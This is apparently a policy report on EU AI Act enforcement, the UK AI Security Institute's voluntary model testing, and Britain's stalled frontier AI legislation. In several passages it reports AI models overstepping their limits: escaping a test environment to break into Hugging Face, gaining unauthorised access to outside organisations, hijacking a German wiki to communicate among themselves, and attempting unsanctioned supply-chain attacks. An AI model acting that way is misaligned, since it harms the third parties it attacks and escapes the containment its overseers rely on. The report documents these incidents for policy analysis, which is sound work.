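The AI Office cannot yet enforce these rules for every model in use. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Until then, a company may have to document a new model but not a similar one from 2024.

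The Commission has promised to place more trust in companies that signed the Code of Practice and wants more detailed answers from the others. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine. Signatories can still be investigated, and the only companies the Commission has publicly named as receiving requests, OpenAI and Anthropic, are both signatories. There is too little public information to tell whether the Commission has treated non-signatories such as Meta more strictly.

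The European Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Most are academics, and no country may have more than three, according to the Commission. Besides raising alerts, the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, but it cannot issue orders or fines.

### From informal talks to formal requests

From August 2025 the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which providers explained how they assessed and reduced risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these talks as "a first tool of choice" and says they would continue, and probably intensify, after 2 August 2026. The office would use its formal powers where talks were not enough.

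The AI Office used its enforcement powers within weeks of gaining them. On 24 August, it sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. Mätzler found the requests more complicated than the title suggested. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions.

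Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that the office asked companies how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Some providers got no such request because the office had already been in close contact with them.

The AI Office sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. In this case, the office seems to have turned to formal powers after talks had failed, as it had said it would.

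### The July 2026 intrusion and later incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in an environment with limited internet access. DW reported that, according to OpenAI, the models found a way onto the open internet and broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face to solve the test. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer.

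The Commission could not yet use its new powers when the Hugging Face intrusion became public, but it could have commented. The Digital SME Alliance, an association of small technology companies, complained that Europe's response "has been silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The Commission's tone was much sharper by September. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Five days later its president, Ursula von der Leyen, was more conciliatory, telling MEPs that she would invite the main developers to discuss how the EU could support their efforts "to pace the frontier" (The News International, *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks*, 2026).

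In October 2026, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Summarising that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) writes that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests.

The European Commission confirmed the requests on 25 November in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It had asked the two companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and security. The scientific panel, which held a special meeting about the incidents on 9 October, contributed some of the questions. A request for information does not open proceedings for a fine, and the Commission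 has announced none.

Another case concerns the duty to report serious incidents without undue delay. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to send messages to one another. Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. He added that such reports must be "precise and accurate" about the measures a company plans to take. The reporting duty already applied in the spring, so a long delay could be a breach if the incident was serious enough to fall under it.

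### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The main legal objection to the investigation is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in the press argue that this exemption puts the incidents outside the AI Office's authority. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters of the think tank cep also concludes that the Act's reporting rules probably don't cover the July intrusion.

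The exemption for testing before release is hard to apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, if it was already on sale when OpenAI ran the test. The Digital SME Alliance pointed out that it was a released product available in Europe. The Act also requires providers of the most capable models to reduce systemic risks from a model's development, and this duty would mean little if it never covered testing. The case for the exemption is stronger for a model that no customer could yet use. Neither the Commission nor a court has publicly settled the question.

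Virkkunen said on 9 October that the EU's existing rules were adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). She may be right about released models, but if the lawyers are correct about testing, the Commission will have no power to act on some of the incidents that worry it most.

Google's concern that outside assessments could expose its intellectual property applies even more to the Commission's evaluators, who can obtain much more than the Code gives anyone. To address this, the procedural rules require experts to keep what they see confidential and to maintain security protocols. The Commission must also consider an expert's security arrangements before appointing them.

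### Too cautious or too small?

Before enforcement began, researchers and civil society organisations wrote to von der Leyen and Virkkunen asking them to use the powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident.

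A Commission official answered that the office intended to keep up a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The office also had a political reason for caution. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". There is no public evidence that this affected the AI Office's decisions.

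The office generally needs information before it can do anything else, so four months without a fine is weak evidence that it is timid. Christoph's comparison with the EU's law on online platforms supports this. The Commission opened proceedings against X, Elon Musk's social network, within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but none of the early cases under the law led to a fine in the first year. A better test will be what the office does if the answers from OpenAI and Anthropic are inadequate.

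The criticism that the office is too small is harder to answer. In July it had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed hiring another 38, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them joined those two teams, the teams would have 110 people between them. The think tank Pour Demain recommends having at least 160 by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Under the Digital Omnibus, the office now also supervises AI products whose provider built the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

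The office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser. The European Commission has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for businesses that build on a provider's model. These channels could help because the office otherwise relies heavily on what providers disclose. For example, most of the public information about the July intrusion came from OpenAI.

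The AI Office is still working out how to conduct the most intrusive evaluations. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. Topics include who is qualified to do this, how long evaluators should stay and when a company may delay or censor their findings. The office also plans to draw on the views of model providers, which will give companies a say in how they are evaluated.

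## The UK's AI Security Institute and voluntary testing

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and it cannot block a release. In the EU, the Commission can fine a company that refuses to let the AI Office evaluate a model. Even so, AISI has published findings about several of the most capable models, while the AI Office has not yet announced a formal evaluation.

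### General principles and a testing institute

According to the IAPP, the prevailing view among British policymakers since 2018 has been that a general AI law would be inappropriate at this stage and that existing regulators can best judge what their sectors need. The 2023 white paper took the same view and proposed no new regulator. The data protection regulator can act against a hiring tool that misuses personal data, and the medicines regulator can act against unsafe diagnostic software. Neither is responsible for the general-purpose model inside the product. The EU's 2021 proposal had a similar gap. In February 2024 the government said legislation was likely eventually, but it would legislate only when "confident that it is the right thing to do".

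AISI fills part of this gap. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it on 26 October 2023, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had spent months recruiting AI and security experts. AISI's founding mission was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". The government set it up to do research and gave it no regulatory powers. It now has more than 100 technical specialists.

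Ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, often with British help, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), which describes AISI as highly effective.

### From company policies to the Bletchley summit

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the idea of a company safety framework in 2023, according to its own *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first such policy that September.

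That same month Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. The government asked them to cover nine areas, and on 27 October it listed replies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published the same day, described good practice in the same nine areas. Much of it came from the companies. Many leading developers had already committed to six of the nine in July 2023, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting the weights from theft. A seventh, "responsible capability scaling", echoed Anthropic's policy. *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, a UK government press release, described capability scaling as something that several companies were "already putting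 into action". The other two areas were monitoring for misuse and checking training data for dangerous material.

Capability scaling is the system of risk thresholds, each with its own safeguards, that the EU's Code of Practice later adopted. The British paper suggested that developers prepare to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. The government wanted thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. It also suggested setting lower warning levels, so that developers would notice when a model was approaching a serious threshold.

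The paper's detailed suggestions gave outsiders a large role. Developers would tell the authorities when a model reached a threshold, and again before release, after adding safeguards and reassessing the risk. They would also describe large training runs to officials before starting them, and report near misses as well as accidents. Outside evaluators would get enough time to test the model, a version without its safeguards, and the ability to fine-tune it. The government had consulted academics and civil society groups as well as companies, and did not attribute individual suggestions. But companies have little commercial reason to propose such frequent reporting to officials, so these parts probably owe more to the academics and civil society groups.

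None of this was compulsory. The government called the paper a "potential menu" and wrote that companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them.

At the summit on 1 and 2 November, more than 25 governments, including those of the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on international cooperation. Four major developers also agreed to open their models to testing before release, the promise that mattered most to AISI. In late April 2024, Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given AISI the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

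### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Britain and South Korea jointly hosted the next summit, in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 they announced that 16 organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025.

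The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, differs from the British paper of seven months earlier:

| Subject | UK government paper, October 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | A menu of suggestions | A voluntary promise by named companies, with a deadline |
| Thresholds | Specific and testable, with governments consulted | Set by the company, with input from its home government "as appropriate" |
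| Stopping | Prepare to pause if safeguards are not ready | Do not develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep risks below the thresholds |
| Telling governments | When a model reaches a threshold, and again before release | Share details unsuitable for publication with "trusted actors", including home governments, "as appropriate" |
| Outside evaluators | Give them time, fine-tuning and a version without safeguards | Consider their results "as appropriate", and explain publicly how outsiders are involved, "if at all" |

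In the Seoul text, the companies made a firmer promise about stopping than the British paper had suggested, but much looser ones about informing governments and giving evaluators access. Neither document explains the difference. The companies had to agree to the Seoul text, so they could have asked for softer wording, but that does not show that they did.

The first company frameworks were also vague about outside scrutiny. METR found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said they intended to "explore" accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by third parties or boards. The Seoul wording on outside scrutiny is closer to the companies' position than to the British government's.

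The commitments define a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, this is the United States, even though Google DeepMind is based in London. Britain helped organise the commitments, but they do not promise AISI access to any of these companies' models.

The British government's main contribution was to get 16 companies, including companies from China and the United Arab Emirates, to publicly promise to follow a practice that few companies had followed before. Ministers at Seoul also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, and the UK government hoped to have proposals ready for the French summit. In November 2026 MPs were still listing the lack of defined thresholds as a gap in British policy.

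### Who kept the promises

The deadline seems to have had some effect. An edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* written between the Seoul summit and the deadline found only three developers with detailed frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted twelve.

At least 18 organisations had signed by then, so if METR's list was complete, at least six of them had no framework. The number could be higher, because the list could include developers that had not signed. The text contained no penalty for missing the deadline.

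Besides publishing a framework, signatories had promised to report publicly on what their models could do and to explain whether governments and other outsiders helped assess the risks. The best-known complaint about these promises concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without its usual model card and published a short one 22 days later. On 28 April Google replaced it with a 17-page version that gave the results of specific tests and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them, according to TIME.

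On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK published an open letter from 60 parliamentarians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, now has 63 signatories, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. They asked the company to:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
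- publish a timeline for the safety reports on all future models;
- state which government agencies and other outsiders test each model, and when.

In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Nolan (2025) reports Google DeepMind's reply that it was keeping its commitments and that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI". The company also told TIME that its other testers included Apollo Research, and that it had shared the model with AISI only after the March release.

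In April a Google executive had given a different reason for the missing report. She said the release was "experimental" and a model card would come with the full launch. This was a weak excuse, because a few days earlier Google had made the model available to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people.

The Seoul text supports only part of the complaint. It requires companies to assess risks before deployment, and Google said it had run its safety tests by then. The text sets no date for publishing the results and largely leaves the use of outside evaluators to the company, so Google could give AISI the model late without clearly breaking its commitment. The letter also called Google's model card "minimal", which was fair to the first version but less so to the second. The parliamentarians had a stronger case on disclosure. Google had promised to explain how governments were involved,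 but it did not confirm AISI's role until five months after the release, when journalists and parliamentarians were pressing it.

Other companies also fell short. When the letter appeared, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. OpenAI took 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool and issued none for GPT-4.1, arguing that the model was "not a frontier model". PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group had chosen Google because it was nearby.

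An MP had already asked the government in July 2025 for its assessment of whether Google had kept its promise over Gemini 2.5 Pro. The minister, Feryal Clark, did not say whether it had. In her answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), she wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements" and that AISI was in discussions with the major developers. She also welcomed Google's latest framework.

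### A new name and three agreements

In February 2025, Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute and refocused it on threats to national security and on crime, such as cyberattacks, fraud, and help with making chemical or biological weapons. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The change narrowed AISI's research less than the new name suggests. The institute has since published work on how AI models persuade people, and it still studies loss of control over AI.

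The government also signed memorandums of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. These agreements are not legally binding. They set out plans for cooperation on safety research, and those with Anthropic and OpenAI also covered the use of AI in public services. OpenAI's also dealt with investment in British infrastructure. The government was therefore seeking services and investment from the companies while AISI examined their models. This gives ministers a reason to avoid quarrels with developers, although it does not show that AISI has softened any of its findings.

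### How a test works

In its first year, the AI Security Institute (AISI) chose to examine mainly systems likely to match or surpass the best available, and considered training compute as one way to identify them. It acknowledged that this method could miss other risky systems. The EU's compute threshold has the same weakness.

The developer decides whether and when to give AISI access. OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release in 2026, whereas Google had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. Testing before release is more useful because the company can still fix a problem or delay the launch. Once a model is public, AISI can test it as any customer could, but it still needs the developer's help to remove the safeguards or see how the model works internally.

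AISI tests what a model can do, how well its safeguards work, and whether it oversteps its instructions. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a test of whether a model could break into a simulated corporate network, called Zero Energy, without help. Many such exercises contain a weakness planted for the model to find, but AISI planted none in this one and had the network's design reviewed for security.

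OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, also succeeded. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to remain unbeaten "for a lot longer".

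The test conditions favoured GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI tested it with its safeguards against hacking switched off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result therefore does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. Testing without safeguards is still useful because it shows what an attacker might achieve by getting around them or stealing the weights. It also gives officials some warning of what less carefully protected models may soon be able to do.

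Testing can itself cause harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that an Anthropic model had exceeded the limits of a cyber test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic examines the incident in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The public sees only the results that AISI or the developer chooses to publish. The 2023 government paper accepted that evaluators might have to withhold trade secrets and anything that would help an attacker. AISI has nevertheless published results that are awkward for the companies it depends on. In September 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* reported that the model attempted unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. This suggests that AISI is willing to criticise a developer in public, though outsiders cannot tell what it has left out.

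AISI's pre-release tests have identified dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. But if a company disagrees with a finding, AISI can only try to persuade it, publish the result or warn ministers. The EU's AI Office could restrict the model or order the company to act. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments differ.

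Ministers have the same difficulty. In an October 2026 press release, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan told developers "do not release the system" if they could not adequately control the risks, which is almost exactly what sixteen companies had promised in Seoul.

### The interruption of autumn 2026

In early September 2026, Anthropic did not give AISI access to its new model, Mythos 5.1. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time AISI had not taken part in pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

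On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and also that the request was made "because they're American companies". Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. Neither company is known to have asked for the restriction, so this was government pressure on the companies, which their earlier agreements with Britain did not prevent.

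The Trump administration reversed its request in October. The Telegraph broke the news on 11 October, and Reuters cited it in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), published by the Straits Times. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That matches the time since Politico's report, but AISI had been without Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 since at least 9 September, so the gap for that model was probably more than a month.

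The next day, in a written statement to Parliament titled *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said the government had been working with developers and the Americans "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. The talks had taken place at the United Nations in New York and at a meeting of AI developers hosted by the King in Scotland. The Dumfries House Principles are named after that meeting. Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models.

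The word "retain" overstated the continuity of access, which had just been interrupted. Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and the reported American request had concerned only OpenAI and Anthropic. The December test of GPT-6.2 Astra is better evidence that cooperation with OpenAI had continued or resumed, since AISI would normally need the developer's help to test a model with its safeguards off.

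Narayan also told Parliament that the government could not "rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess the risks. AISI gives Britain the expertise to make its own assessment, but it still needs the companies to provide their models and the US government not to object. MPs have proposed a legal right of access, which would give a developer a reason to resist a US request to withhold its models but would not bind the US government.

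## The UK's promised law on frontier AI

Labour originally planned to give Britain a legal right to test frontier models. Its manifesto for the July 2024 election promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". More than two years later, the government has not introduced a bill, and ministers say an international agreement should come first.

### How the bill slipped

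In the King's Speech on 17 July 2024, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. This was weaker than the manifesto commitment, and the accompanying list of bills did not include one on AI.

Ministers still intended to legislate. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the developers' voluntary agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an independent body. Press reports described a short bill that would have required developers of large language models to give AISI their models for testing. Companies that already shared their models would have had to change little, but they could no longer have chosen to stop.

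In February 2025 The Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle now wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright. The House of Lords had been fighting the government over AI companies' use of creative work, and ministers needed to offer its members something. The broader plan tied rules for a few AI developers to a dispute involving publishers and record labels across the country.

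By November 2025, people expected the law in mid-2026, according to Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025). But the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 contained no AI bill. It did include regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators relax some existing rules for a company and supervise the results. These can help a business try out AI in a regulated field such as medicine, but they place no duties on the developers of frontier models.

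Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) reports that Burnham spread responsibility for technology policy across government. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now attends Cabinet and works in both the Cabinet Office and the business department.

Pressure for a law grew after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that month. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights examined problems with existing protections, from testing before sale to uncertain legal liability, and called for comprehensive AI legislation. More than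 70 MPs and peers also asked Burnham to support a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026).

Narayan (2026) wrote to another committee chair on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He sounded less open to legislation at Labour's conference soon afterwards, where he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there.

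John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, which is not a ban. Narayan's argument also concerns only models built in Britain. The manifesto's promise would mean little if it did not cover models that American companies build elsewhere and sell to British customers.

### What companies recommended

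Companies have disagreed about whether frontier AI needs its own regulator. When the Conservative government published its white paper in 2023, techUK, the main technology trade association, supported the "context-specific, principle-based approach", which left regulation to existing bodies. DeepMind also welcomed it. Google took a similar position in the United States that year, recommending that a central body advise existing regulators.

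At least in 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft wanted much stricter rules than the bill Labour later planned. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the American think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful frontier models. Microsoft's policy paper *Governing AI*, published in May 2023, proposed licences for both the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Under a licensing system, companies need permission before they can go ahead, whereas Labour's bill would have required only that they submit to testing.

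Anthropic's position was closest to Labour's plan. Its 2024 paper *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* argued that the public could not rely on developers to check their own work. It recommended outside testing of the most capable models, with limits to avoid burdening small companies.

These papers all appeared before the 2024 election, so they are poor evidence of what the companies told ministers about the bill. OpenAI's position had changed by March 2025, when it asked the White House to protect developers from state AI laws and proposed that developers cooperate voluntarily with the federal government.

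The companies were much more united on copyright. OpenAI told a House of Lords committee in 2023 that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials". The government later proposed letting developers train on published work unless the owner objected. OpenAI and Google both asked for a broader exception in their replies to the consultation. Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, also wanted an exception for AI training. Labour's testing bill would not have directly affected most of its members because they were too small, but many start-ups need data.

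The 2025 decision to combine testing and copyright in one bill therefore probably did more harm to the testing plan than open opposition from developers. At least one major developer had publicly supported outside testing, whereas almost any decision on copyright would have angered either the AI companies or the creative industries. However, the government broadened the bill in response to pressure from peers and rights holders, so the delay alone does not show that AI companies got their way.

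### Meetings, jobs and pressure from Washington

Starmer's adviser Varun Chandra held 16 undisclosed meetings with American technology executives during the period in which the bill was postponed twice. These meetings gave the companies opportunities to make their case in private, but there is no public account of what anyone said about the bill.

Some people have also moved between government and the companies. Matt Clifford, who advised Starmer on AI and wrote the government's 2025 plan for it, has since taken what Onwurah's letter calls a "global lobbying role" at Anthropic. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what checks the government had made. Anthropic's head of policy for Europe, Lord Booth-Smith, was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak set up AISI. Such people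 know how ministers make decisions and whom to call, but their careers are not evidence that they opposed a law.

There is better evidence that the US government influenced the timing. The Guardian's February 2025 report cited Labour sources who said ministers were reluctant to legislate before they knew what the US government would do. Two weeks earlier, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had warned at a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. According to CSIS, the US government has also opposed attempts by American states to regulate frontier AI, so it probably would not have welcomed a British law.

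In September 2025 the British and American governments signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, a non-binding agreement on AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. They agreed to promote "pro-innovation" AI policy and to have AISI work more closely with its American counterpart. At the same time, American companies announced £31 billion of investment in Britain, most of it from Microsoft. The deal still allowed Britain to pass an AI law, but it gave ministers more to lose from a dispute with the United States.

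The United States suspended the deal that December. The reported complaints were about matters other than the AI bill, including Britain's tax on digital services and its food standards. The suspension showed that Washington was willing to use technology cooperation as leverage, but not that it had done so over the bill. Ministers had already postponed the bill twice before they signed the deal.

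### The committee's ten gaps

On 13 October 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned former employees of AI companies, then the companies, and finally AISI and senior officials. A former OpenAI researcher told the MPs that AI firms were taking "catastrophically high" risks (Koopman, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, 2026). The company witnesses were Booth-Smith for Anthropic, Tom Duff Gordon for OpenAI, Owen Larter for Google DeepMind and Rob Sherman for Meta (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *AI adoption, safety and governance*, 2026).

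The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) had suggested some questions in advance, including whether testing before release should be compulsory and whether companies would accept a duty to report incidents in which a model deceived people or got around its safeguards. The next day the committee opened a long-term inquiry. Its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, said that companies could not have the "freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control", according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

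The committee's report followed on 18 November. Seven of the committee's 11 members belong to the governing party. The report identifies ten gaps in British policy:

| Subject | What Britain lacks |
|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Official definitions of the harms and levels of risk that society will not accept |
| Access to models | A legal power to obtain a model for testing |
| Safety claims | Independent checks on what companies say about their own models |
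| Work inside the company | Controls on training, on internal use before release and on containment |
| Release | A duty to produce evidence of safety first |
| Incidents | Compulsory reporting |
| Power to stop | Authority to restrict or halt a model's deployment |
| Irreversible release | Stronger safeguards where a developer cannot take a model back |
| Liability | Adequate ways for people to get compensation or other remedies |
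| Whistleblowers | Sufficient protection for employees who report dangers |

Several of these gaps depend on one another. A right to test a model achieves less if nobody can act on the result, so the committee wants a regulator able to halt models. But the regulator would need to know what level of risk justifies a halt, and the government has not defined one. Defining that level will be difficult. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them.

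The gap on irreversible release mainly concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Nobody can recall the copies, so any check has to come before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that Chinese developers are releasing more and more of these models, and that the models' low price will probably speed up adoption.

To close the gaps, the committee suggests that five approaches may be necessary together:

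- targeted laws and regulations against known risks;
- a legal duty on developers to prevent harm;
- a set of digital rights, with remedies for people whose rights a company breaches;
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm;
- an international convention on AI safety.

Unlike a list of required tests, the duty to prevent harm could cover new dangers without a new law each time. British health and safety law already places a general duty of this kind on employers, who must take reasonable steps against hazards that no specific regulation mentions. But companies and regulators may disagree about what is reasonable until a court decides, and a case about a frontier model could easily last longer than the model stays in use.

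The committee also makes an economic case for regulation. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points to Britain's annual productivity growth, and it argues that people will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. Narayan had said much the same in evidence to the UK Parliament in February, so ministers and the committee agree that trust matters. But the OECD figures do not measure how much regulation would increase trust, or how much it would slow companies down.

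### A global code before a British law

Burnham set out the government's alternative on 30 November, when he appeared before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the other Commons committees. The previous day, the AI Security Institute (2026) had written to warn him that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, although it was highly uncertain about this. Companies were already using AI to build their next models.

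Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, for 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit that November. Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published a transcript in which Burnham gives four principles for it:

- people must be able to control AI, notice when it is going wrong and intervene;
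- developers must tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts must be able to check how developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies;
- governments and developers should direct AI towards beneficial uses and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

Byrne told Burnham that these principles echoed his committee's report. Both cover incident reports and independent checks, but the committee wants British legal duties and a regulator, whereas Burnham was offering principles for negotiation.

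Burnham said his intervention had come from conversations with AISI, other leaders and the AI companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry had told him "intervention is needed". Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he had discussed the proposals that weekend with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. This is unusually direct evidence that companies contributed to a British policy. They seem to have argued for more government action, but the evidence does not show whether they wanted a British law. Byrne pressed Burnham on whether the companies would accept his principles, noting that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about its safety work.

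When MPs asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first. This order makes sense because if major economies agree on similar tests, a developer does not have to satisfy a different set in each country, and it gains less by moving to the country with the weakest rules. The government has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, many of which have nothing comparable.

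However, the summit will take place more than three years after Labour's manifesto promise, and Burnham accepted that governments might need to introduce safeguards before then. An agreement among G20 leaders would not bind companies by itself, so Britain would still need a law to enforce the agreed principles at home, though the negotiations could delay it. The government has set no timetable for a bill. In November it told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that existing specialist regulators would continue to play their role.

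### Would a law cost Britain access to new models?

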